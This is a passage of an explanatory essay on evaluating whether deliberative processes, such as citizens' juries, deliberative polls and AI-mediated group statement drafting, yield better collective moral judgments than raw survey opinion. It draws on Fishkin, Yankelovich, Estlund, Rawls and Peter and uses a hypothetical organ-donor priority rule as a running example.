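# Judging whether refined collective moral judgments improve on raw opinion

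## Raw opinion, refined judgment and five ways to compare them

A collective moral judgment is a group's answer to a question about what is right, such as whether the law should permit assisted dying. The cheapest way to get one is a survey. Since the 1970s, governments, health services and researchers have also brought groups of citizens together, given them evidence and time to argue, and recorded the group's final answer. The organisers usually say that this answer is better than the survey's. Their claim is hard to check because there is no agreed moral answer to compare either one with. The people who ran the events have also done most of the checking so far. Takeuchi (2021), in *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics*, reviewed 29 evaluations published between 2004 and 2019 and found few by independent researchers and no standard way of reporting results.

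Raw opinion means the answers people give to a moral question without added information, discussion or time to reflect. A refined output is the verdict, vote or written statement that a group process produces from raw opinions. In *Strategies of Public Consultation*, the political scientist James Fishkin (2006) called opinion "refined" when it comes from deliberation that exposed people to a wide range of views backed by sincere arguments and reasonably accurate information, and "raw" when it does not. His definition concerns how people arrived at an opinion, not whether the opinion is good.

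Suppose a health ministry is considering a rule that would give people registered as organ donors priority if they ever need a transplant. The ministry surveys 1,000 people, and 62% approve. It then gives the same question to 20 citizens, who spend four days on it and reject the rule by 13 votes to 7. Which result should the ministry trust, and for what purpose?

### What a survey answer records

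The 62% may reflect what respondents had in mind when asked rather than a settled view. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, noted that the same people give different answers at different times, and that seemingly trivial changes to a questionnaire change their answers. They therefore dropped the assumption that most people have opinions as specific as the questions pollsters ask. They proposed that most people have conflicting views on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are on their minds at the time. For example, a respondent who has just read about the transplant waiting list might approve of the donor rule, then disapprove a week later when thinking of a cousin whose illness rules out donation.

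People sometimes answer survey questions without having a view. Fishkin recounts how the researcher George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which did not exist, and large percentages offered an opinion. Years later the *Washington Post* asked about repealing the act, telling half the sample that President Clinton wanted repeal and the other half that the Republican Congress did. Respondents had little to go on except the sponsor's name. Fishkin explains such answers with the economist Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance", which holds that a person with one vote in millions has little reason to study the issue.

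All this evidence concerns political questions, many of them obscure. Raw opinion may be much firmer on a moral question that people have faced in their own families.

### What a process adds

A group process can add information, opposing arguments, discussion and time. It also needs a rule for turning many views into one output, either by combining votes or by drafting a text. Many of these processes are minipublics, such as citizens' juries and deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens, usually chosen partly by lot, learn about and discuss an issue.

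In a citizens' jury, organisers give 12 to 25 people a question, called the charge. Witnesses with knowledge of the subject present evidence, the jurors question them, a facilitator keeps the discussion fair, and the jury delivers a verdict, usually with recommendations. Bryant and Hall (2017), in *Citizens Jury Literature Review*, trace the method to the Jefferson Center in the United States in the 1970s, which intended juries to last four to six days. Juries are often shorter. In a review of 66 health juries that Bryant and Hall cite, two thirds lasted one or two days. Fishkin argues that with 12 or 18 jurors, nobody can credibly establish that the group represents the public.

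The deliberative poll is Fishkin's answer to that complaint. Organisers draw a random sample, often of several hundred people, and give them a questionnaire. The participants then meet for a weekend with balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups under trained moderators, and question competing experts. At the end they answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. The result is the new distribution of individual answers, not a joint verdict. Some organisers also give the questionnaire twice to a control group that does not deliberate. According to *Considered Opinions*, a study of deliberative polling in Britain, an ordinary poll is meant to show what the public "actually thinks", and a deliberative poll what it would think with more thought and information.

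AI-mediated drafting replaces the meeting with written exchanges. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, the Habermas Machine, built largely at Google DeepMind. Each member of a group of up to five writes a short paragraph giving a position and reasons. A language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, such as 32. A second model, trained on rankings by earlier participants, predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines these predictions to pick the ones the group will see. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system then drafts revised statements, the members rank those, and they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this design with Pol.is,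 a platform that uses votes to map where participants disagree instead of working towards a single text.

The three methods add very different things to raw opinion. A juror hears witnesses and argues with other jurors for days. A participant in AI-mediated drafting never talks to the others, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of the information people bring. A finding that one method improves on raw opinion is therefore weak evidence that the other two do.

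### Yankelovich's marks of public judgment

In *Coming to Public Judgment*, the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich drew an early distinction between mass opinion, which is offhand and unstable, and public judgment, which people reach after working through an issue. Yankelovich (2004), in *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice*, listed three flaws of mass opinion: preferences shift easily, they contradict one another, and people are not fully aware of what their own view would lead to. Public judgment, by contrast, is stable and consistent, and the people who hold it accept its consequences.

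His favourite evidence was health care. Support for President Clinton's plan averaged 71% across some 17 polls, but fell to 34% when interviewers pressed respondents and they began to realise that the plan had costs and might affect quality. Yankelovich (1992), in *How Public Opinion Really Works*, had already described a case in which politicians relied on raw opinion and had to reverse course. Polls found that 69% of older Americans supported a programme to cover catastrophic illness, and in 1988 Congress capped their hospital costs. It had to repeal the law a year and a half later because older people had never agreed to the higher premiums that funded it.

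Yankelovich did not think that a briefing pack would fix this. He held that pollsters and the media grossly exaggerate the role of information, and that forming a judgment is as much emotional and moral work as intellectual. He counted seven stages, from first awareness of a problem to a responsible moral judgment, and thought a complex issue needs at least ten years to pass through them. Four days is very little by comparison, although he praised the deliberative movement and thought well-run dialogue could shorten part of the process. He also tried to measure the firmness of opinions directly. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion* describes his "Mushiness Index" as resting on four questions: how far the issue affects respondents personally, whether they have enough information, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and how firm their position is.

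These marks are attractive because a pollster can score them without taking a side. The ministry can check whether supporters of the donor rule still support it next month, and whether they still do after learning that people whose religion forbids donation would wait longer for a kidney. But this neutrality is also a weakness, because a dogmatist's views are stable and consistent too. Yankelovich complained of clever people whose coherent ideology left them unable to perceive reality. Acceptance of consequences is the most demanding mark, but somebody has to choose which consequences to mention. The 34% came from interviews that mentioned the costs of the Clinton plan, and the figure might have been different if interviewers had dwelt on the costs of leaving people uninsured.

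### Why a change of opinion is not yet an improvement

Organisers of deliberative polls put much weight on how far opinions move. Fishkin estimates that between half and two thirds of the policy attitudes they measure change significantly. Such changes show that the process had an effect, but not that the effect was good.

Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling?* gives the results of a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma. After discussion, agreement that the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, and support for hiring more Roma police officers rose from 32% to 56%. Agreement that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease also rose, from 60% to 69%. Many readers will call the first two changes progress and feel uneasy about the third. Since all three changes came out of the same discussions, these readers are using their own moral views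 to judge the process.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a small experiment in Colorado. In it, 63 citizens discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, in groups drawn either from liberal Boulder or from conservative Colorado Springs. Discussion made the liberals more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Because the two sides moved further apart, discussion cannot have brought both closer to the right answers, whatever those are. The size of a shift in opinion is therefore not a measure of its quality. The result does not discredit deliberative polls, which avoid groups of like-minded people by assigning a random sample to small groups at random.

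The case for calling a change of opinion an improvement is strongest when people also correct a factual mistake. In a 2003 American poll on foreign policy, the share of participants who knew that foreign aid makes up 1% or less of the federal budget rose from 18% to 64%. The group had wanted aid cut or abolished, and afterwards a majority wanted it increased. Participants had clearly lost a bad reason for their old view, but aid's share of the budget does not settle how much a rich country owes to poor ones.

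The opposite mistake is to conclude that a process that changes nobody's mind has added nothing. In 2024 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics commissioned a citizens' jury on assisted dying in England, in which 20 of 28 jurors (71%) voted for changing the law, seven voted against and one was undecided. *Exploring public views on assisted dying in England* (Hopkins, Ingram and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% and 70% agreed in two national surveys of about 2,000 people each, one before the jury and one after it. The match is less surprising than it looks, because the organisers had recruited jurors to mirror the public's existing attitudes. They also did not track when jurors changed their minds, so the totals cannot show whether the same people were in favour at the start and at the end.

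The jury added conditions and reasons. According to a Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) briefing for Parliament, jurors wanted experts to develop a safeguarding framework before any legislation. They limited eligibility to terminal conditions, partly because they doubted that anyone could define or measure "intolerable suffering", and could not agree on how close to death a patient should be. Survey respondents were offered fixed periods, and 70% supported a six-month prognosis and 64% a twelve-month one. The jury's failure to agree may well be more useful to a legislator than these percentages.

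### Three things "better" can mean

Calling a refined output better than raw opinion can mean that it is closer to the right answer. Yankelovich came close to saying this when he called public judgment a valid form of knowledge. For the donor rule, it would mean that rewarding registered donors really is unfair, and that the 20 citizens saw this and the survey respondents did not.

A more modest claim is that the output better expresses what these people value. This can be true if the citizens care about not punishing people for their faith or medical history and the survey question never brought this to mind, even if they discovered nothing about fairness in general. Fishkin's idea of showing what the public would think under good conditions fits this claim best, though he goes further and says that such conclusions have a "recommending force" for everyone else.

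Or the output may be more legitimate as a basis for decisions, meaning that the ministry has better grounds for acting on it and the public has better grounds for tolerating it. Most official guidance is about legitimacy. The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* include criteria on whether the framing was unbiased, facilitators were neutral, members had an equal chance to speak and the authorities responded, but none on whether the recommendations were correct. Critics dispute legitimacy too. Takeuchi cites the objection that minipublics give unelected citizens a privileged role in shaping policy.

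One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A fair and open jury can reach the wrong verdict on a question that a secret committee gets right. A process may also show very accurately what a group values, even if the group values keeping outsiders off the waiting list.

### The five tests

Researchers have compared refined judgments with raw opinion, or with each other, in five main ways. The examples below apply each one to the donor rule.

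| Test | What the ministry would do |
|---|---|
| Endorsement after reflection | Once the four days are over, ask the 20 citizens in confidence whether they agree with the verdict. |
| Endorsement by a fresh sample | Show the verdict to people from the same population who took no part, and ask whether they accept it. |
| Expert review | Have ethicists, transplant doctors or other specialists rate the verdict and the reasons behind it. |
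| Stability across reruns | Repeat the process with 20 different citizens, or with a new random start if an AI system drafts the text, and see whether the output is the same. |
| Robustness to wording | Ask another group whether people who have not registered should wait longer for a transplant, which describes the same rule, and see whether the verdict holds. |

Each test suits some meanings of "better" more than others. The citizens are well placed to say whether a verdict expresses their values, while acceptance by outsiders bears more on legitimacy. Expert review seems closest to checking whether a verdict is right, but it risks circularity because experts need a moral view to grade it. Reruns and rewordings can show that a verdict depended on who took part or on the exact wording, which counts against it under any of the three meanings. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing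 them, because a group can make the same mistake every time.

Some recent designs for AI-supported deliberation already keep several of these measures separate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) proposes separate ratings of participants' endorsement, of legitimacy, and of clarity, informativeness and fairness as scored by outside evaluators. *Agora* (2026), which describes a system for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, includes a scoring guide that rates a statement's quality independently of its popular support. Its example is "the wage should be fair", which may win high support and still deserve a low score. Similarly, in the donor case, "Everyone who needs a transplant deserves fair treatment" would probably win over all 20 citizens and a fresh sample, and hold up under any number of reruns and rewordings, but the ministry would still not know whether to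 adopt the rule.

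## Arguments about whether a process can be checked without knowing the right answer

The ministry would have no difficulty with the donor rule if it had what philosophers call a procedure-independent standard, a measure of the right answer that does not refer to the process that produced the answer. A criminal trial has one, because the accused either committed the crime or did not, whatever the court decides. The donor rule may have one too, but nobody can state it in a form that everyone accepts. The ministry therefore has to judge the citizens' verdict by how they reached it, and it needs some reason to think that their process works.

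### The thermometer problem

Williams (2025), in *Does this democracy work?*, uses an example from the philosopher of science Hasok Chang to explain why such a reason is hard to find. A chemist who measures the temperature of some water gets a useful reading only if her thermometer is accurate. To check that, she needs water whose temperature she already knows, but she cannot learn its temperature without an accurate thermometer.

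Williams argues that "epistemic democrats" face the same circle. These philosophers defend democracy not only because it is fair but because it tends to make correct decisions. They trust a decision because the election behind it was reliable. To find out whether the election was reliable, they would have to know whether the decision was correct, which is what people disagree about. The argument applies equally to a citizens' jury. The ministry trusts the 20 citizens because four days of evidence and discussion seem a good method, but it could confirm this only by checking that the method leads to the right verdicts.

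A method's success in one place is limited evidence that it will work in another. Williams cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's example of Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers on certain conditions and improved child welfare. Thirty countries copied it, and many failed because they lacked the clinics that had made it work in Mexico. A jury method that worked well in one country may similarly depend on something local, such as expert witnesses whom both sides trust.

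### Declaring the process correct

The simplest way to avoid the problem of checking a thermometer without knowing the true temperature is to define the temperature as whatever the thermometer reads, so that the thermometer cannot be wrong. Williams rejects this because scientists keep replacing thermometers with more accurate ones, which would make no sense if the old ones were right by definition. The political equivalent is the view that whatever a majority chooses is right because the majority chose it. Epistemic democrats reject this because it implies that no majority has ever made a mistake.

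A milder version of the claim is only that the process was fair. Estlund (1997) replies in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that nothing is fairer than flipping a coin. If the ministry wanted only a fair way to choose, it could flip a coin over the donor rule and save four days. Most people would find that unacceptable, which suggests they expect a vote to do better than chance at finding a good answer.

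Estlund also criticises people who value deliberation because it responds to good reasons but deny that its results come any closer to a correct answer. If a process picks out the better reasons, there must be a standard of "better" that is independent of the process. Organisers who report that their jury "weighed the arguments well" are therefore implicitly making a claim about right answers.

### Judging only what goes in

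Epistemic democrats usually take another approach, which Estlund compares to how scientists defend their methods. Scientists argue that a method tends to find the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be. Similarly, people with no view on the donor rule can still think that jurors who heard both sides are better placed to judge it than jurors who heard one. Williams calls this the formal solution because it assesses the votes and arguments that enter a process, not the decision.

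Its best-known version is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of people, n, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each votes independently and has the same probability, p, of being right. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. If p is above one half, the sum rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, three voters are right 65% of the time and 21 voters 83% of the time. If p is 0.4, however, 21 voters are right only 17% of the time, and adding more makes things worse.

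Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, illustrates the theorem with 1,000 people who are each right 51% of the time, and treats a correct majority as almost certain. The probability is actually closer to three in four, and it takes about 10,000 such people to reach 98%. The general point still holds, because a tiny advantage for each person becomes a large one for a big enough group.

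The theorem requires sincere and independent voters and a question with only two answers. The ministry's question has two answers only because somebody decided not to put other versions of the rule to the citizens. The most troublesome condition is that p must exceed one half. To measure p on moral questions, a researcher would already have to know the right answers. Estlund points out that p can easily fall below one half, because people's mistakes can be systematic. In a society where most people were racist, political decisions about race might be wrong nearly every time.

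The ministry's figures show how much depends on this condition. If everyone has the same probability p of being right and both answers start out equally likely, the odds that the majority is right equal p/(1 − p) raised to the power of its winning margin. The survey's margin was 240 people, and the jury's was six. If each survey respondent was right 51% of the time, each juror would have to be right about 83% of the time for the jury to outweigh the survey. But if respondents were right 49% of the time, their 62% approval would be equally strong evidence against the rule. Nobody can measure moral competence finely enough to tell 51% from 49%.

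The calculation also assumes that votes are independent, which is doubtful for jurors who have spent four days talking to each other. Estlund notes that people can influence one another and still be independent in the sense the theorem needs, but that nobody understands well how much influence is too much.

Robert Goodin and Estlund once tried to estimate voters' competence from the votes alone. If 98% of people vote one way, their average competence is either 0.98 or 0.02. Neither is believable, so they inferred that voters must have been following one another. The same reasoning applied to the survey gives 0.62 or 0.38, and we cannot tell which from the vote. In such cases, Goodin and Estlund presumed that people are competent until someone shows otherwise. Williams objects that nobody presumes laypeople are competent at mechanical engineering.

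Another approach measures competence on something observable. William Berger and Adam Sales studied American presidential elections since 1980 and found that voters usually chose the candidate who was better for economic growth. Their model implied that the popular vote would have gone the other way in at least five elections if voters had judged economic progress at random. Williams accepts the finding but denies that it shows competence about justice. The better candidate for growth is sometimes the worse candidate overall, and voters who pick the right candidate because of growth may be right by luck. Experiments that give groups questions with known answers also measure something other than competence on moral questions.

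Faulty inputs can still be a good reason to distrust a result. Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, the Leave campaign made misleading claims about the cost of EU membership. Williams agrees that if many voters believed these claims, that is a good reason to doubt the result. But it is not decisive, because voters may have chosen correctly despite the claims, or even because the claims cancelled out some other mistake. In the donor case, the ministry might discover that a witness had given the jurors a false figure for waiting times. It could then discount the verdict without taking a view on the rule. Finding no such fault would remove one reason for doubt but would not show that juries are reliable.

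Even proof that a process is reliable might not change anyone's moral view. Estlund imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement, 999 of them true. Someone with no strong opinion on the subject draws a card stating that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible. Estlund doubts that she now has very good reason to accept the statement, though she would if it were factual. His doubt seems too strong, since she should surely bet heavily on the card being right. But the card doesn't tell her why assisted suicide would be permissible, and a jury verdict without reasons doesn't give outsiders an explanation either.

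### Finding fixed points

Chemists also hoped to escape the circle by finding temperatures they could know without a thermometer. If water boils at 100°C, a thermometer that reads 100 in boiling water is right at that point, and perhaps at others. Williams describes two flaws in this method. Impurities can raise the boiling point, and chemists could not always detect or remove them. A thermometer can also be right at 100 and wrong at 50 if its mercury expands unevenly.

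Estlund proposed moral fixed points, which he called "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. Everyone should want to avoid these, so an observer does not need a full theory of justice to check whether democracies avoid them. He argued that if democracies do avoid them, this would support the idea that they also do well on other matters.

Williams replies that people disagree about the list. Some would add deaths from suicide and drug overdoses, and some would leave out epidemics. They also disagree about cases, such as whether the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq belong with the world wars. A state that deserves to fail may pass on a short list, and one that deserves to pass may fail on a long list. Scoring democracies on both lists does not help, because some people will think the long list too short and others will think the short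 list too long. Even an agreed list would not settle how well people decide other matters, because they have so much to lose from a famine or a war that they may take care over these and be careless about everything else.

A citizens' jury that meets once to discuss organ donation has no record on famines. The organisers could still add a question whose answer nearly everyone agrees on, such as whether a hospital may refuse a patient a kidney because of her race. The ministry would have good reason to ignore the jurors' other verdicts if they said yes, but it would learn very little if they said no, because almost any group would say the same.

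Factual questions provide firmer points to check a process against, but Williams notes that even experts who agree on all the facts often differ in their values. Factual accuracy still has some effect on moral judgment, as the American poll on foreign aid showed.

### Adjusting the process and the verdicts together

Williams finds the solution chemists eventually used, which Chang calls "epistemic iteration", more attractive than judging inputs alone. People first judged the temperature of water by touch. They noticed that fluids expand when they feel hotter, and built instruments without a scale that showed changes in temperature. Then they used boiling water as a fixed point and marked a numerical scale. Later they found that the boiling point varied more than they had thought, and switched to the steam from boiling water, whose temperature was steadier. At each stage chemists relied on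 beliefs that they later corrected, partly with instruments built on those beliefs.

Chemists could never check a thermometer reading against the true temperature, only against their other beliefs about water and thermometers. Williams thinks people who evaluate democracies should work the same way. Suppose they judge a recent election reliable and a recent war justified. Later research shows that reports on the war left out important facts, and they now think the war was a disaster. They must then ask whether the election was less reliable than they thought or whether they have misjudged the war. They keep revising both judgments as new research arrives, until the two fit together.

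The ministry could work in the same way, without checking any jury's verdict against the right answer. If it learned that a witness had misled the jury with a false figure, it would trust the verdict less. If a second jury with correct figures also rejected the rule, the ministry would regain some trust in the first verdict and might conclude that the false figure had mattered little.

Williams acknowledges that this is much harder in politics. Judging whether a state is reliable involves many more variables and value judgments than judging a thermometer. Citizens who believe that their democracy works badly may also stop voting carefully and so make it worse, whereas public opinion about a thermometer has no effect on it. Researchers must therefore convince the public as well as each other. The public may suspect them of incompetence, of protecting their careers or of serving outside interests,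 and may sometimes be right. Williams leaves open whether mutual adjustment is attractive given these difficulties.

### Rawls's competent judges

The philosopher John Rawls faced a similar circularity in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to use the judgments of sensible people as evidence for moral principles, but those judgments would be worthless as evidence if "sensible" meant "applies the right principles". He therefore defined competent judges without mentioning what they decide.

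Rawls's competent judge needs no more than normal intelligence and an average person's knowledge of the world, but must know the facts of the case. The judge must also be reasonable, following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, staying willing to reconsider and trying to allow for personal biases. Finally, the judge must understand the conflicting interests, through experience or imagination, and give each the same care as his own. Rawls chose these traits because he believed they help people find things out. He contrasted them with the standards of ideologies, which credit one race, class or group with special knowledge of justice.

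Rawls counted only some of a competent judge's verdicts as evidence, and he called these "considered judgments". The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked carefully into the facts after everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak, and must feel certain of the answer. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably a familiar one. The judgment must also be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them decided one way, a third the other way and the rest did not know, none of their answers would count.

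Finally, the judge must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because the verdict could not then support that principle. For example, some of the 20 citizens may have voted for the donor rule because they believe that people should receive only what they are willing to give. Their votes show that they hold this principle but are not independent evidence for it.

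Rawls then asked what principles would produce the same answers if someone applied them deliberately to the same cases. He proposed four tests of such a principle:

1. It matches the considered judgments of competent judges across a wide variety of cases.
2. Competent judges come to accept it after open discussion and after comparing it with their own considered judgments.
3. It resolves existing disputes and hard new cases in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. His example of a long-standing dispute is punishment.
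4. When it conflicts with some considered judgments, the judges conclude on reflection that those judgments were mistaken and keep the principle. For example, people often blame others for traits they could not have chosen to change, and withdraw the blame when someone points out the principle that forbids it.

He did not expect any principle to pass all four tests completely, and thought that ethics would have to work "piece by piece".

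This approach defines a good judge without reference to their verdicts, and organisers of minipublics could copy it by choosing and briefing participants without regard to their likely votes. But the definition still has moral content, because it requires judges to give every interest the care they give their own. That is a demanding kind of impartiality, and a person who thinks that family comes first does not meet it. Estlund argues more generally that any list of moral qualifications will be as controversial as the claims of an alleged moral expert.

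Under the stability condition, Rawls counts a judgment as considered only if competent judges largely agree on it, so their agreement cannot serve as extra evidence that it is correct. A 13 to 7 vote on the donor rule would probably not count as a considered judgment.

### Whether reflection only tidies prejudice

Philosophers use "reflective equilibrium" to mean revising particular judgments and general principles in light of each other until they fit. The standard objection is that people can remove the contradictions among their prejudices and still be prejudiced. In the racist society that Estlund describes, citizens could compare their judgments with their principles, resolve every conflict and end up more confidently racist.

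One reply is that the method does not start from every judgment, since Rawls excludes those that people make out of fear or self-interest, in ignorance of the facts, or without hearing everyone concerned. Many racist judgments would not survive these conditions, especially if the judge had to imagine the victims' interests as his own. This is a good reply, but it depends largely on the impartiality requirement, which a convinced racist would reject.

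Another reply is that reflection can overturn the judgments it started from, as in the fourth of Rawls's tests. He added that it is desirable, though not essential, to find a convincing reason why the old judgment went wrong, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias. Evaluators of minipublics can look for such reasons. If jurors change their minds on learning that a figure was false, both supporters and opponents of the donor rule can accept that explanation of the earlier mistake. A change that nobody can explain could as easily be a new mistake.

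Defenders can also cite the thermometer, since chemists started with touch, a poor guide to temperature, and still developed accurate instruments. But hot water makes a hand feel hot whatever the person believes about heat, and nobody has shown that unfairness acts on moral judgment in a similar way. Rawls treated the causes of moral judgments as irrelevant to his method, so his work does not help here. Moral judgment is also unstable, since even professional philosophers' judgments can depend on the order in which they consider cases.

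The charge is therefore partly right. Reflection can expose mistakes that conflict with something else people believe, but not mistakes shared by all the participants, judges or repeated runs, because their agreement would look the same whether they were right or wrong. The best protection is probably to include people who do not hold the mistaken assumption, though nobody can be sure in advance who they are.

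### Disagreement about the standard itself

Even if the ministry found a defence of its jury that satisfied its own officials, it would still have to offer that defence to people who think the verdict wrong. *Disagreement and epistemic arguments for democracy* (Ingham, 2013) asks whether any such defence can work, given two positions that may be incompatible. Epistemic democrats want to show that democratic institutions tend to produce reasonable outcomes, without presupposing a controversial view of what the outcomes should be, just as a scientist can justify a research design without presupposing the hypothesis she is testing. But many philosophers also hold that disagreement about laws and policies is permanent, and that it limits how anyone may justify democratic procedures.

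The question is hard because, as Estlund shows, a voter on the losing side who hears that the majority is probably right can answer that its decision is evidence of poor judgment. She has no more reason to trust the majority's competence than to trust her own moral view. After the jury voted 13 to 7 against the donor rule, a supporter of the rule could say the same to the ministry.

Estlund's own solution is to claim less for the process, requiring only that it be fair, do better than chance, and be the best such process that reasonable citizens could all accept. Its decisions can then be binding even when they are wrong. He compares this to a criminal trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours should not punish him themselves, because trials are good enough at finding the truth to deserve respect even when they fail. This is an attractive account of why the ministry might act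 on a verdict that many people reject, but it still needs evidence that the process does better than chance, so a milder form of the circularity remains. Estlund lists favourable conditions, such as varied life experience among participants and judging arguments without regard to who makes them, but does not claim to have shown that they are enough.

In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter (2008) goes further and gives up the independent standard. She argues that people hold different values for good reasons, and that those who measure decisions against one correct answer tend to treat lasting dissent as error, when it may show people what they have not yet understood. She adapts four conditions from the philosopher of science Helen Longino: there must be public places for criticism, both sides must respond to it, claims must be judged by public standards, and nobody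 should gain intellectual authority from wealth or power. Peter holds that a decision is legitimate if it comes from deliberation that meets conditions of this kind and is politically fair.

This view also gives her an answer to the coin toss, since people who deliberate learn from each other, which they cannot do by tossing a coin. An evaluator could check whether the ministry's jury met Longino's conditions without having any opinion on organ donation. But the organisers could no longer claim that the jury came closer to the right answer than the survey did, because Peter's account has no right answer to compare them with.

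Peter (2016) takes a less drastic position in her later work, *The Epistemic Circumstances of Democracy*. She keeps accuracy as the aim and asks when anyone can check it. A town that needs to know whether a planned bridge is stable should ask its engineer, because there is no need for a vote when somebody already knows the right answer. Deliberation matters most when informed people disagree and neither side can show that the other has made a mistake, as may happen over whether a minimum wage causes unemployment. She argues that both sides then have reason to become less confident and to move towards each other, and that this has value even if their beliefs become less accurate.

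For the donor rule, this suggests that transplant doctors should estimate how many extra kidneys the rule would yield, and that citizens should debate whether it is fair. It also suggests that both the 13 and the 7 should become less sure of their views. An evaluator could check whether they had, although on Peter's account this would not prove that either group had moved nearer to the truth.

### Three questions to put to any test

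A content-neutral test is one that an evaluator can score without saying which moral verdict is right. An evaluator can check, for example, whether jurors would vote the same way next month and whether they heard witnesses from both sides. If a ministry instead marks a jury down because three ethicists support the rule that the jury rejected, its test presupposes which verdict is right. The ministry could then have asked the ethicists and skipped the jury.

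**Does the test presuppose the process?** A test is circular if a process can pass it only when the evaluator assumes that the verdict, or the process itself, is already sound. Suppose an evaluator uses a checklist to confirm that a jury had balanced witnesses, neutral facilitators and equal speaking time. The checklist is content-neutral, but it only establishes that the jury followed its design. This is evidence of a better verdict only for someone who already believes that juries of this design reach better verdicts. An organiser makes a similar mistake if he defines considered opinion as whatever people think after a deliberative weekend, and then reports that the weekend revealed it.

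**Was the process optimised for the test?** An optimised-for test measures what the designers built or trained the process to maximise. The Habermas Machine shows people the statements that its model predicts they will rank highest, so high rankings from those people are mainly evidence that the predictions are good. Similarly, someone who sets a thermometer's scale by marking the mercury's level in boiling water as 100 learns little about its accuracy when it reads 100 in boiling water. She needs to try it at a temperature she did not use to set the scale. For a group statement, that could mean asking people outside the group, or asking members something the designers did not train the system to predict. Failing an optimised-for test is still informative, because if members reject a statement drafted to please them, the ministry has little reason to try it on anyone else.

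## Surveys of the people who took part

Organisers usually evaluate a minipublic by asking its members what they thought. In 2020 the OECD found that members' own reports accounted for 67% of evaluations, academic analysis for 17% and independent evaluation for 7%. Members know things that outsiders cannot easily observe, such as whether they felt rushed or were afraid to speak. But many have never attended such an event before and have nothing to compare it with. The OECD therefore recommends using their answers as one part of an evaluation by independent people who have seen other processes.

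An exit survey can ask members whether they liked the process, whether they learned enough, and whether they agree with the result. Only the last question measures endorsement after reflection. In the donor case, the seven citizens who voted for the rule may have enjoyed all four days and still think the verdict wrong. Their answers are more useful to the ministry than those of the other 13, who already showed their agreement by voting for the verdict. If five of the seven say in confidence that they now accept the verdict, the ministry has learned something it could not learn from the vote.

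### Fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews

A Citizens' Initiative Review, used in Oregon and tried elsewhere in the United States, brings together 20 to 24 people to study a proposal the public is about to vote on. They hear from campaigners on both sides and from experts, then write a statement for voters with the key facts and the arguments for and against. Researchers surveyed 318 panelists at fifteen reviews between 2010 and 2018, which covered subjects such as marijuana legalisation and rent control. Panelists rated the discussion at the end of each day and the whole process on the last day, and more than 98% responded.

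Panelists were very satisfied, giving an average rating of 4.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether they had learned enough to make an informed decision, they gave an average rating of 4.65. Panelists who thought the review had weighed the arguments rigorously were more satisfied, by about half a point for each extra point on the rigour scale. The same was true of those who thought the discussion had been respectful and open to everyone. The researchers concluded that the theory behind deliberation appears sound, but this is weak support for it, because the same people rated both the process and their own satisfaction, and a panelist in a good mood may have marked everything up.

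Neither rating predicted how far panelists changed their minds. A panelist could find the process excellent without changing her opinion, which is another reason not to treat changes of opinion as a sign of quality.

Panelists at five-day reviews were more confident than those at four-day reviews that they had learned enough (4.83 against 4.57), and they reported larger changes of opinion. This fits the common-sense view that people need time, although panelists at the longer reviews did not rate the process as clearly more rigorous. However, the five-day reviews were also the first four, held in 2010 and 2012, so something else about the early years may explain the difference.

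The researchers also had a problem with memory. In most years they asked about earlier opinions only at the end, because the organisers did not want to push panelists into forming an opinion before the review. In 2014 they asked beforehand and found more change. People who looked back were more likely to say they had been undecided. A ministry that wants to know whether its panelists changed their minds should therefore ask for their opinions on the first morning, even though answering may make some of them a little more attached to their first view.

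Members also have trouble noticing what their discussion left out. Psychologists who study small groups have found that people tend to discuss what everyone already knows and sometimes don't mention a fact that would have changed the decision. A group that did this would probably still call its discussion thorough. Their experiments mostly used short tasks and participants with little at stake, and a well-run jury with witnesses should do better.

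Ratings also depend on what people compare the event with. Abdel-Monem and colleagues found in 2010 that participants of color rated deliberation more highly than white participants did, because they more readily compared it with other settings in which they had fewer chances to be heard. Two equally good panels can therefore get different scores because their members differ.

Low scores on these surveys would be alarming, but high scores are so common that they are weak evidence of whether one process is better than another, and no evidence of whether a process's output improves on raw opinion.

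### Confidential answers, later surveys and control groups

People who have given up four days have a motive to believe the time was well spent. A juror who has grown fond of the other 19 may also not want to spoil the last afternoon by objecting. Organisers have three fairly cheap ways to reduce these biases.

The simplest way to remove the pressure to say the right thing in front of the group is to let people answer in private, as deliberative polls and most evaluations already do. This does not help if the pressure has already led a juror to sincerely talk herself into the majority's view.

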